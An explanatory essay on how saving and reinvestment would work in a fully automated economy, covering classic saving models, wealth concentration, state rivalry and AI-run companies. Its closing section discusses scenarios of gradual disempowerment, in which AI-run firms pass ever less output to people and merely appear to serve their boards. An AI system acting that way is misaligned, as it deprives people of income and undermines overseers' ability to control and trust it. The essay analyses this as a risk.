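Suppose two households each have 100 units of capital, and AI labor will be worth 1,000 units in total. If one household saves 10 more units, its share of the AI labor rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, a gain of 24 units. The other household has the same incentive, but if both do this, each still receives half of the AI labor, and both have given up consumption for capital they would not otherwise have wanted. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

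The next table gives interest rates in the first year of the simulation. Expected arrival dates come from either the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra or the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Forecast | One-year rate, λ = 0 | One-year rate, λ = 1 | 30-year rate, λ = 0 | 30-year rate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

The one-year rate is higher under the Metaculus forecast because that forecast puts a higher probability on AI arriving within a few years. Raising λ to 4, which favors the rich much more strongly, adds only 1 to 2 percentage points to the one-year rates.

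Interest rates rise even though extra saving makes capital more plentiful and lowers what it earns in production. In the model, owning capital brings a claim on future AI workers. Lenders give up that claim, so they demand a higher rate to make up for it.

With λ at 1, households initially save about 80 percent of output. With λ at zero, they consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. Both results assume an η of 1, and the difference comes entirely from the contest for AI workers.

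Maresca considers a saving rate of 80 percent extreme and expects limits on borrowing, more gradual automation and differences in beliefs to lower it. Most households probably don't share the forecasters' expectations, so low interest rates today would not refute the model.

A more serious limitation is that the model holds the number of AI workers fixed. In a fully automated economy, anyone with capital could build more of them, so early savers would gain little beyond the ordinary return on their investment. A contest like Maresca's would still be likely over things nobody can make more of, such as land and political influence.

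## Whose income is saved: workers, capital owners and companies

The owner in the Ramsey model receives all output and decides how much of it to reinvest. In today's economies, workers, shareholders and companies each receive part of the output and save different shares of what they receive. Automation could therefore change the reinvestment rate by moving income from one group to another, even if no group changed the share it saves.

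### Wages, profits and total saving

Kaldor (1956), in *Alternative Theories of Distribution*, divides income into wages and profits, with profits covering all income from property. Workers save a share s_w of wages, and those who receive profits save a share s_p. Economists call these shares saving propensities. Total saving as a share of output is then

s = s_w × (wage share) + s_p × (profit share)

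Kaldor expected the share of profits that is saved (s_p) to be higher than the share of wages that is saved (s_w), even if property were spread evenly, because most profits go to companies, which keep much of any additional profit in reserve.

The next table compares three economies. Each saves 26 percent of output, about the world's current rate, when wages are 60 percent of income. Saving propensities are gross and stay constant as the wage share falls.

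| Wage share | Workers save 10%, owners 50% | Everyone saves 26% | Workers save 34%, owners 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 40% | 34% | 26% | 22% |
| 20% | 42% | 26% | 18% |
| 0% | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| Growth in the standard example at zero wages | 25% | 8.2% | −0.2% |

The three economies have the same saving rate today, but under full automation one grows by a quarter each year and another doesn't grow at all.

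Kaldor used the formula in the other direction, taking investment as given and asking how saving adjusts to match it. When companies invest more, the added demand raises prices relative to wages. Income moves from workers to profits, and saving rises because owners save more of it than workers do. In the economy where workers save 10 percent and owners 50 percent, raising investment from 26 to 30 percent of output requires the wage share to fall from 60 to 50 percent. Workers' consumption then falls from 54 to 45 percent of output, while owners' consumption rises from 20 to 25 percent.

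Kaldor notes that this adjustment stops working if wages would have to fall below subsistence. Under full automation there are no wages to reduce, so investment could take a larger share of output only if owners, or people living on transfers, consumed a smaller share. Lower prices relative to wages also couldn't help workers buy what owners don't. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how output could then fall even though machines could produce more. If most people have no money and those who do are satiated, companies cut both production and investment.

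### Does workers' saving affect growth?

Workers who save come to own capital and receive part of the profits. Pasinetti's *Rate of Profit and Income Distribution* (1962) argued that Kaldor's model was untenable unless it accounted for this, and that correcting it led to a more general result.

Suppose capitalists live entirely on profits and save a share s_c of them after depreciation. If they own K_c of capital and it yields r, they add s_c × r × K_c each year, so their capital grows at the rate s_c × r. When an economy grows steadily and each group's share of the capital stays constant, the whole economy must grow at that rate too:

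g = s_c × r

Workers' saving does not appear in this equation. For example, an economy might have 400 units of capital and a net output of 100, of which 24 go to profits and 76 to wages. The return on capital is 6 percent, capitalists save half of their income, and the economy grows by 3 percent a year.

| Share of income workers save | Capital workers own | Capital capitalists own | Total net saving |
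|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 141 | 259 | 12 |
| 10% | 317 | 83 | 12 |
| 12% | 400 | 0 | 12 |

Workers who save more own more of the capital, but total saving stays the same.

In Pasinetti's setting, population and technology determine growth, so the return on capital has to adjust. If capitalists saved only 30 percent of their profits, capital would have to yield 10 percent. Under full automation, technology determines the return, and growth depends on how much capitalists save. In the standard example capital yields 60 percent, so an economy whose capitalists save half of their net income grows by 30 percent a year.

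The last row of the table illustrates the objection in Samuelson and Modigliani (1966), *The Pasinetti Paradox in Neoclassical and More General Models*. Pasinetti's result holds only while s_w is below s_c times the profit share, a threshold of 12 percent here. If workers save more than that, their capital outgrows the capitalists' until workers own practically all the capital. Capital per unit of output is then s_w/g, which doesn't depend on the capitalists' saving rate.

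Automation weakens this objection. If profits rose to 80 percent of total income, workers would have to save 40 percent of their own income to displace capitalists who save half of theirs. If wages fell to zero, workers would have to save as large a share of their income as capitalists do.

Pasinetti's result also depends on a lasting class of capitalists, which may not exist. A later version replaces that class with companies. According to *Cambridge Equation and the Neo-Pasinetti Theorem*, workers' saving still has no effect on the profit rate, which depends on growth, on how much profit companies retain and on how much of their investment they finance from outside. Solved for growth, the relation is

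g = s_f × r / (1 − i)

where s_f is the retained share of net profit and i is the share of net investment that companies pay for by selling new shares. In the standard example, companies that retain half of their profits and sell no shares grow by 30 percent a year. If they raise a fifth of their investment from outside, they grow by 37.5 percent. But somebody has to buy the new shares, and without wages the buyers would have to use their dividends. They would need to save a quarter of them.

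### Who saves today

US evidence suggests that richer people save a larger share of their income. In 2004 Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes estimated saving rates of less than 5 percent for the poorest fifth of households and more than 40 percent for the richest 5 percent. They tried to compare households by their lasting income, since people also tend to save more in unusually good years.

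Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016) found that, over about a century of US data, the bottom 90 percent of families by wealth saved about 3 percent of their income on average, the next 9 percent saved about 15 percent, and the top 1 percent saved 20 to 25 percent. These figures count companies' retained profits as saving by their shareholders.

If owners in the standard example saved 20 to 25 percent of their net income, as the top 1 percent of Americans do, the economy would reinvest 31 to 36 percent of gross output and grow by 12 to 15 percent a year. This reinvestment rate is well above the world's current rate but below most of the rates that the Ramsey model gives for the same economy. Rich Americans may save less than the owners in the model because they have never faced returns of 60 percent a year.

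Rising asset prices can make the rich look thriftier than they are. Suppose a company worth 1,000 retains 100 in profit and builds machines with it, so its shares rise to 1,100. Another company's shares also rise from 1,000 to 1,100, but only because investors have become more optimistic. Both groups of shareholders are 100 richer, but only the first company has added to the capital stock.

Andreas Fagereng, Martin Holm, Benjamin Moll and Gisle Natvik (2019) used Norwegian tax records to separate saving out of income from capital gains. Excluding capital gains, households saved roughly the same share of their income across most of the wealth distribution. Wealthier households accumulated more wealth mainly because they held on to assets whose prices rose. If this is true in general, moving income to the rich would raise reinvestment much less than the US figures suggest. But capital gains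 on shares partly reflect retained profits, so excluding all gains can understate what owners save through their companies.

Peter Chen, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2017) found that household saving funded most of the world's investment in the early 1980s, but by the 2010s companies' own saving funded nearly two thirds of it. Companies' share of investment did not rise to match. They used the extra saving to rely less on other people's saving, build up cash and buy back more of their own shares. High company saving therefore doesn't guarantee that companies will invest more.

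Labor's share of income also fell in many countries over this period, typically by a few percentage points. Even in the economy where owners save 50 percent and workers 10 percent, a five-point fall would raise the overall saving rate by only two points. Other changes, such as China's growth, could easily hide an effect of that size, so the recent past is a poor test of Kaldor's theory.

### Could automation reduce saving?

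Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna (2018) assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their model, automation moves income toward these groups, and output and inequality rise. Real wages fall at first and can take generations to recover.

Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff (2012) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion with a model that divides people by age. In it, smart machines replace young, unskilled workers and make older, skilled workers more productive. The young earn less, so they save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation starts with less capital and earns even less. *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Sachs and Guillermo LaGarda, has a similar mechanism. As Imas summarizes it, automation can make wages collapse, which reduces saving and then shrinks the capital stock.

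A simple example shows how much the two predictions differ. An economy produces 100 units of output, 60 of which are paid as wages. Automation raises output to 120 but cuts wages to 36.

| Who saves | Saving before | Saving after |
|---|---|---|
| Workers save 10%, owners 50% | 26 | 45.6 |
| The young save half of their wages, the old consume all they own | 30 | 18 |

In the economy where only the young save, output would have to double to 200 to keep saving at 30 once the wage share falls to 30 percent. Without wages or inheritances, the young would have nothing to save.

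Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can either raise or lower the capital stock, and places the US economy near the boundary. Capital falls in a scenario where automation displaces many low-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to gain skills and sends much of the profit to owners outside the country's households. Capital rises if productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. The pessimistic scenario is a stress test, and saving is only part of the reason for its result. Bayraktar also assumes that automation makes existing capital obsolete, which raises depreciation from 6 to about 18 percent a year at the level of automation that companies choose. In a closed economy, any owners outside the household sector would still have to consume or reinvest their income.

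Models in which the old consume everything overstate the problem, since wealthy people often leave large inheritances. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, use a less extreme assumption. Each year a fraction p of households consume their entire wealth, for example because they are about to die and do not care about heirs. Other owners supply enough capital to make up for this only if the return is high enough:

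r − ρ = p × η × (capital's share of net income)

Here the discount rate ρ already includes p. In this model, automation permanently raises the return by increasing capital's share. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, although interest rates on safe assets fell.

With full automation, the same assumptions imply growth of (r − ρ)/η − p. Suppose owners in the standard example have a curvature η of 1.5 and discount the future by 6 percent a year for reasons other than the risk of losing their wealth. Growth is 36 percent if p is zero and 29 percent if p is 4 percent. It stops only if p, the share of wealth lost to consumption each year, reaches about 22 percent. The conflict between generations therefore threatens saving much more before full automation, when returns are lower and wages still fund part of investment.

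### When automation can pay for itself

Automation might undermine its own funding if it cuts the wages that help to pay for it. Edhan and Hellman ask when it stops needing workers' saving. Their model includes ordinary capital, human labor and artificial labor, meaning AI and robots that do workers' tasks. Artificial labor takes the place of workers in production, but people can own it and invest in more of it, as with capital. The economy reaches "breakaway" when

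saving from capital and artificial labor ≥ investment that continued automation requires

The required investment is enough to replace worn-out capital and automate further tasks at a given pace. Breakaway can come long before full automation, while people still do many tasks. But an economy that has automated nearly everything may still depend on workers' saving.

A further step of automation changes total output and also moves income from workers to the owners of artificial labor. The shift in income can be large enough to raise non-labor saving even if output falls. In a simple version of the model, output is

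Y = BK^0.4 M^0.6, where M = [(1 − β)√L + β√Λ]²

Suppose an economy has 64 units of artificial labor for every 100 of human labor, and the automated share of tasks rises from 50 to 60 percent. Suppose also that workers save 10 percent of their wages and capital owners save 30 percent of their income.

| | 50% of tasks automated | 60% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Wages | 33.3 | 26.5 |
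| Income from artificial labor | 26.7 | 31.9 |
| Income from capital | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Saving from capital and artificial labor | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Saving from wages | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Output falls because more tasks now depend on artificial labor, which is scarcer than human labor, but owners' saving rises by 1.2. If continued automation requires 20.5 units of investment before the step and 21 after it, the step brings the economy to breakaway even though it lowers output.

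It is less clear why companies would take such a step. In the example, a unit of artificial labor initially costs a quarter more than a unit of human labor, so a profit-maximizing company would normally keep its workers. Edhan and Hellman assume the required pace of automation rather than deriving it from companies' choices. Subsidies or excessive optimism might lead companies to automate at that pace. The result is purely theoretical, and the model has not been fitted to data.

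Breakaway can happen without wages falling. Adding artificial labor without automating more tasks always increases saving from capital and artificial labor. It also raises wages if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labor is less than 1 divided by capital's share of income. In the example, the elasticity is 2 and the threshold is 2.5, so wages rise, by about 0.4 percent for a 10 percent increase in artificial labor.

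Companies might also stop relying on workers' saving before they have to. If outside money costs more than using their own profits, and replacing it quickly adds expense, starting early can save them money. Edhan and Hellman show that an investor who expects wages to shrink may begin to cut back on workers' saving while it is still worth using.

The model assigns saving propensities to kinds of income, although people decide how much to save. Guillermo Lagarda, Gabriel Marin and Paulina Verastegui (2026) study how the ownership of AI capital affects household saving and investment, which Edhan and Hellman see as a natural extension of their model. Suppose half of the income from artificial labor in the example went to households that save 10 percent of it instead of 30 percent. After the step, saving from capital and artificial labor would be 18.1 instead of 21.2, and the economy would not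 reach breakaway.

### When saving rises with wealth

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, drops the assumption that saving propensities are constant. Workers in this model consume all their wages, while capitalists value wealth for its own sake and save more as they grow richer. In the long run, the return they require falls as their wealth W rises:

required return = ρ/(1 + θW)

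where θ measures how much they value wealth. If ρ is 5 percent and θW is 0.25, they require 4 percent. If their wealth quadruples, they require only 2.5 percent. AI moves income to capitalists and so makes them willing to hold a much larger capital stock. The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, and it stays at the low level if investors value capital correctly.

Temporary overoptimism can move the capital stock from a low level to a high one. Rising share prices are not saving, but they make building new capital more profitable, and capitalists consume less to pay for it. The machines remain when prices fall back, and if the economy has built enough of them by then, capitalists are rich enough to keep the capital stock high. If prices fall too soon, the capital stock shrinks back to the low level. Wages are higher in the high-capital economy, although workers receive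 a smaller share of output.

In Caballero's model, the economy can use only a limited amount of AI capital, so the return eventually falls as capital accumulates. In the standard example, the return stays at 60 percent, so owners would build capital even without inflated share prices.

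## How the thriftiest owners and states outgrow the rest

The reinvestment rate of a fully automated economy could rise even if no owner changed the share of income they saved. Owners who reinvest more come to own more of the capital, so their saving rates count for more in the average.

Suppose two groups of owners in the standard example start with equal amounts of capital. One reinvests 70 percent of gross output and the other 50 percent, so their capital grows by 39 and 25 percent a year.

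| Year | Thrifty group's share of capital | Average reinvestment rate | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 63% | 34% |
| 10 | 80% | 66% | 36% |
| 20 | 94% | 69% | 38% |
| 33 | 99% | 70% | 39% |

In general, if owner i holds a share pᵢ of the capital and that capital grows at the rate gᵢ, the economy's growth rate g rises each year by

Σ pᵢ(gᵢ − g)²

The economy's growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of growth rates among owners, weighted by their capital. Variance can't be negative, so growth keeps rising until nearly all capital grows at the same rate. A thrifty group that starts small still comes to own most of the capital, but it takes longer. If it started with 1 percent, it would own half after 33 years and 99 percent after 66.

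The other group's capital and consumption still grow almost 4,000-fold in 33 years. It becomes poorer only relative to the thriftier group, but relative wealth matters for buying land or influencing a government.

The same difference in thrift has little effect at today's returns. If capital yields 5 percent and two groups save 70 and 50 percent of that return, their wealth grows at rates only one percentage point apart. The thrifty group would need about 460 years to own 99 percent of their combined wealth.

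### From Ramsey's conjecture to constant returns

Ramsey ended his 1928 paper by predicting that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Mitra and Sorger (2013) describe how later economists tested this prediction in *On Ramsey's conjecture*. Becker (1980) first proved it in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In Becker's model, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, and households can't borrow against future wages. Once the economy in the model stops changing, the household with the lowest discount rate owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

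Suppose one household discounts the future by 3 percent a year and another by 5 percent. The first keeps adding capital as long as it yields more than 3 percent, which pushes the return down to that level. The second household then earns too little to make waiting worthwhile, so it consumes its capital until none is left.

Becker's proof covers only this final state, and an economy might never reach it. In versions of the model with discrete time steps, theorists have found endless cycles and a case in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's paper, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, found that less patient people can keep some capital if the population grows and newcomers arrive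 without wealth.

Full automation removes the wages that support everyone else in Becker's model, but it also keeps the return on capital from falling. Hayashi explains that when the return is constant, households divide into those whose wealth shrinks toward zero (or subsistence) and those whose wealth grows without limit. In the standard example, only people who discount the future by more than 60 percent a year would run down their capital, so nearly everyone who starts with capital would get richer, though at different speeds.

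In the Ramsey model, an owner's wealth grows at the rate (r − ρ)/η, where ρ is the owner's discount rate and η is the curvature of their utility. The most patient owner's wealth therefore doesn't necessarily grow fastest. In the standard example, wealth grows by 29 percent a year for an owner with a ρ of 2 percent and an η of 2, and by 33 percent for one with a ρ of 10 percent and an η of 1.5. The less patient owner eventually holds nearly all the wealth. Curvature doesn't affect Becker's result because consumption no longer grows in the final state.

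### Mistakes and risk

Owners also differ in how well they invest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked whether markets move wealth toward people with accurate beliefs. They found that they do if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event. Survival then depends only on people's discount rates and beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a survival index, which amounts to

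−ρ − I

where I measures how far a person's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Whoever has a lower index than someone else eventually loses practically everything.

For example, suppose a new machine design works 60 percent of the time, and an investor thinks it works 50 percent of the time. Then

I = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02

The mistake slows the growth of this investor's wealth as much as adding two percentage points to their annual discount rate, ρ. If their ρ is 2 percent, they will still outlast a perfectly informed investor whose ρ is 5 percent.

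This result may not hold in an automated economy. Blume and Easley assume that total resources stay within fixed bounds, and they warn that their conclusions can fail if the economy grows too quickly. They can also fail when markets are incomplete. In an earlier version of the 2006 paper, Blume and Easley (2002) explain that someone who is too optimistic about an asset may save enough to outweigh their bad investments and drive out people who know better. Undue pessimism can have the same effect, depending on a person's preferences. Owners may therefore outgrow others by saving too much rather than by judging well.

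Even owners who agree on the odds have to decide how much to risk. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins each bet with probability q. Betting everything each time gives the highest average result but leads to certain ruin. The gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if they bet a fraction 2q − 1 of it each time, which is 20 percent when q is 60 percent. The table shows what happens to one unit of money after 100 such bets.

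| Share bet each time | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

A few enormous winners account for the high averages. The rule also requires the gambler to reinvest their winnings. Kelly notes that someone who can bet only one new dollar each week should bet it on whatever has the highest expected payoff.

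Trammell and Patel apply this to an automated economy. If everyone saves the same share and can make the same investments, people who invest roughly by Kelly's rule will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually. But that may take a long time if gamblers' risks are independent. Suppose 1,000 owners bet everything ten times and another 1,000 follow Kelly's rule. About six of the first group will have any money left, but each of the six will have 1,024 times their original stake, and together they will have about four times as much as all the Kelly bettors. After 20 rounds, probably none of the first group will have anything left. The largest fortunes early in an industrial explosion might therefore belong to reckless owners who got lucky. Trammell and Patel advise people who start far behind to take unusually large risks, since they have no other hope of catching up.

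### Why falling returns would no longer limit inequality

The title of Trammell and Patel's essay refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when workers are scarce, the return on capital falls and wages rise as the rich accumulate capital. If owners add 10 percent to the capital stock and the return falls by 15 percent, their income falls by 6.5 percent. Under full automation the return would stay the same, and their income would rise by 10 percent.

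This is consistent with Becker's model, in which one household ends up with all the capital even though returns fall, because the other households keep their wages. According to Trammell and Patel, capital has historically received only 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries, so even extreme inequality of wealth left most income to workers. Full automation would remove this limit on capital's share.

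Trammell and Patel expect income to become extremely unequal even if everyone saved the same share of it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that it could settle at around 0.95 after automation, because the companies that gain most have few owners. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock held by US households, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Real estate makes up about half of the poorer group's wealth, and most of it is ordinary homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy.

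Differences in returns would widen the gap further. Between 1980 and 2010, US universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns on them. Many fast-growing companies are also closed to small investors, and private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell was less worried about this, because most capital is still in public companies and AI could make it cheaper for private ones to go public.

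### What could break up large fortunes

Thrifty people have always built fortunes, but no fortune has taken over the world economy. Trammell attributes this partly to "dissipation shocks", such as heirs who squander the fortune or foundations that spend it. Patel adds that before index funds, even careful heirs couldn't easily buy a share of the whole economy. A very small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created now, and a fortune not invested in that part would have stagnated.

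High returns would make fortunes much harder to break up. A family whose wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's becomes 35 percent richer relative to them over a 30-year generation. An heir who loses 26 percent of the fortune cancels that gain. If the family's wealth grows 14 points faster, as in the standard example, an heir would have to lose 98.5 percent of it to cancel the gain.

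Thrifty owners can come to hold most of the capital even if thrift doesn't run in families. Suppose a thirtieth of all capital passes to heirs each year, and each heir is equally likely to reinvest 70 or 50 percent. In the standard example, thrifty owners would still hold about 90 percent of the capital in the long run, and the average reinvestment rate would be 68 percent. If their capital grew only one percentage point a year faster than other owners' capital, as in today's economy, they would hold 57 percent.

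Families that want to keep their position would have a strong reason to restrict what their heirs can spend. Today a young person can recover from a lost inheritance by working and saving. Trammell and Patel point out that without wages, neither the heir who wastes a fortune nor that heir's descendants could rebuild it. They expect more families to use trusts that pay heirs an income without letting them spend the capital. Most Western countries abolished the fee tail, an older and stricter form of this restriction, one to two centuries ago. In the coin-toss example, binding trusts would raise the economy's average reinvestment rate only from 68 to 70 percent, but they would largely determine which families owned the capital.

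Charitable foundations could grow even faster. US law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, but in the standard example they could still grow by 55 percent a year. If they started with 1 percent of all capital and everyone else reinvested half of their output, foundations would own half of all capital after about 15 years.

In the same interview, Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. Imas argues that people usually accumulate it partly to win admiration, and that they eventually spend it or, like earlier industrialists, build libraries. Trammell replies that some people already seem never to have enough, and that a few of them would be enough because their wealth would outgrow everyone else's. The reply is convincing if these few can keep their property and pass it on to someone equally determined, or if they live much longer than people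 do now.

Insecure property is a more serious obstacle. If thieves, rivals or tax collectors took 14 percent more of the thrifty group's capital each year than of the other group's, the thrifty group would lose its advantage. A large fortune is also an obvious target. If its owners had to divert 20 percent of their output from building machines to guarding them, they would grow no faster than the owners who reinvest half. A war that destroyed the same fraction of everyone's capital would leave their shares unchanged. If it destroyed half of the thrifty group's capital and none of the other group's, it would set the thrifty group back only five years.

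Scarce land would slow the thrifty but probably not stop them. As land becomes more important, the return on machines falls and differences in saving matter less each year. But impatient landowners can sell their land to patient owners or borrow against it. Becker's model suggests the patient would eventually own the land too, unless the law prevented its sale.

### Reinvestment races between states

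*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same arithmetic to countries. Two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at a rate of 0.80 a year if it saved everything. If one saves everything and the other saves half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that such competition among states, companies and individuals could push reinvestment above what a single planner would choose.

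Two years is too short for countries that are only beginning to automate. In Binder's own model of the transition, limiting reinvestment to 50 percent barely delays early growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand much faster anyway. A country that started with more of those industries, or automated a year earlier, would gain more than one that consumed less. Saving would matter more later. If China and the United States were both like the standard example and kept their 2025 investment shares of 39 and 21 percent, China's output would double relative to US output about every 5.5 years.

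A state can also outgrow others by attracting their capital. Suppose investors hold equal amounts of capital in two countries, maintain it in both, and put all new investment into one. At a 5 percent return, that country has twice as much capital as the other after eight years. At 60 percent, this takes eight months. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon outgrow all the others combined and threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

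A country that consumes half of its output in the standard example still grows by 25 percent a year, and having a richer neighbor doesn't by itself force it to reinvest more. Many small countries today live next to much larger ones without trying to match their investment. The pressure comes from the possibility that the larger country will use its size to coerce the smaller one. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses whether having twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That seems doubtful if the larger country merely has twice as many of the same machines, but more plausible if the additional output also speeds up research.

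If a rival is a real threat, it is dangerous to wait before matching its reinvestment rate. A country that reinvests half of its output for two years while its rival reinvests everything will stay half the rival's size, even if it then reinvests everything too. Both countries could instead agree to reinvest half, which would leave their relative strength unchanged and let their people consume far more. Large factories and power plants are hard to hide, so such an agreement might be easier to monitor than one on software, but each side would still need to be confident that it could catch cheating within months.

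Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage that might let them win the industrial race even if they lost the race to build advanced AI. In an interview summarized by Wilbin, the AI researcher David Duvenaud says that a government that restricts its citizens' freedoms could have an advantage over a democracy, because citizens whose work nobody needs can only demand a larger share of what machines produce.

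The historical evidence that autocracies reinvest more than democracies is mixed. China has kept its investment share high for longer than any other large economy, but Japan and South Korea reached about 40 percent as democracies. In wartime, Britain moved 38 percent of its national income to military use within two years, more than Germany did at its fastest. Democracies may find high reinvestment harder to sustain without a visible threat, particularly if most voters live on public payments.

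Autocracies also have weaknesses that automation wouldn't remove. They can waste much of what they invest, as Soviet planners did, and private owners have less reason to build if they fear confiscation. A ruler who fears being overthrown also has less reason to put off consumption. In the Ramsey model, a ruler with an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 10 percent would reinvest 62 percent of output, but only 38 percent if the ruler expected a 25 percent chance each year of losing everything.

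## Who decides on reinvestment when companies are run by AI

Most shareholders leave investment to the directors they elect, who decide how much of the profit to keep. In a fully automated economy, AI systems might make that decision for most companies. How much output people received would then depend on what those systems chose and on whether anyone could overrule them.

### How companies decide what to pay out

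American shareholders generally can't order a company's board to pay a dividend or buy back shares. If they want more cash, they have to elect other directors or sell their shares.

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers tend to keep too much cash in the company instead of paying it out to shareholders. Growth gives managers more power, usually raises their pay, and creates senior jobs with which they can reward their staff. If the company funds itself, they also don't have to explain their plans to new investors. The conflict with shareholders is worst when a company has a lot of free cash flow, the cash left after it has funded every project that earns more than investors could get elsewhere.

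Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and then demand fell. The industry was rich and needed to shrink, but managers kept drilling. Exxon bought a maker of office equipment and Mobil bought a retailer. One analyst estimated that from 1982 to 1984, each dollar that large oil companies spent on exploration and development yielded anywhere from less than 60 cents to 90 cents of value.

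Debt can force managers to pay out cash. Managers can cut a dividend, but if the company misses an interest payment, lenders can take it to bankruptcy court. A takeover can also force a payout, because the buyer can replace the managers. Shareholders gained more than $17 billion from three oil mergers, and the threat of a takeover alone made Phillips and Unocal pay out cash.

In Lambrecht and Myers's *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (2007), managers pay out just enough to keep investors from taking control. Suppose a company would be worth 100 to its shareholders if it paid out all it could, but only 40 if they dismissed its managers, because nobody else could run it as well. The managers then need to offer payouts worth only slightly more than 40. Shleifer and Vishny explain in *Management entrenchment* how managers can widen the gap between these two values by expanding the company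 in directions that suit their own talents.

### What changes when a company needs no workers

Today, a company that pays no dividends still supports households through its payroll. If it earns 100 after paying its suppliers, spends 60 on wages and keeps the other 40, its workers can buy 60 worth of goods. A fully automated company that kept its profits would pass nothing to people unless it paid taxes or bought something from them, such as land, minerals or handmade goods. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) asks what will happen if AI agents on the social network Moltbook get a currency and start paying people to do tasks. Under full automation, purchases from people would probably be small.

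In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies mostly serve people because they need workers and because workers have money to spend. If companies stopped needing workers, people would have to rely on ownership or political power for their income.

### The selection argument

Competition might deprive people of income even if no AI system were trying to do so. The economist Armen Alchian described the mechanism in 1950. In his example, travelers choose roads at random, but only one road has gas stations. An observer can predict which road the remaining travelers will be on without knowing anything about their plans. Profitable habits can spread among companies in the same way, since unprofitable companies close and others imitate the successful ones.

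Applied to payouts, the argument has four steps:

1. AI-run companies differ in how much of their output they pass on to people.
2. Companies that pass on less can build more machines, so they grow faster.
3. Other companies copy them or become a smaller part of the economy.
4. People therefore receive a shrinking share of output.

The same arithmetic applies to thrifty and less thrifty human owners, but here the companies that grow fastest might have no owner who ever plans to consume the proceeds. The table shows how this would work in the standard example. At first, 99 percent of capital belongs to companies that pay out half of their gross output, and the other 1 percent belongs to companies that pay out 2 percent. People consume everything they receive.

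| Year | Capital in low-payout companies | Share of all output paid to people | Total payouts, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 5% | 48% | 3.5 times |
| 10 | 23% | 39% | 12 times |
| 15 | 61% | 21% | 45 times |
| 20 | 89% | 7% | 200 times |

People's share of output falls sharply, but the amount they receive grows greatly. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even their basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. If the price of land rose in proportion to output, people in the table's example could afford only about a seventh as much land in year 20 as at the start, even though they could buy 200 times as many manufactured goods.

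In *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined an economy with no human purpose. One company uses mining robots to produce steel, another uses steel to produce mining robots, and they trade with each other forever. Alexander noted that this might not happen, because the first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop. He thought such a loop could arise only by accident, perhaps because each company in a long chain slightly misjudged what the next one wanted.

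Andrew Critch describes a less accidental route in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In this story, companies adopt software that manages better than people do, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that can run without outside supplies. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers do in another, but both versions end the same way because competition favors faster production.

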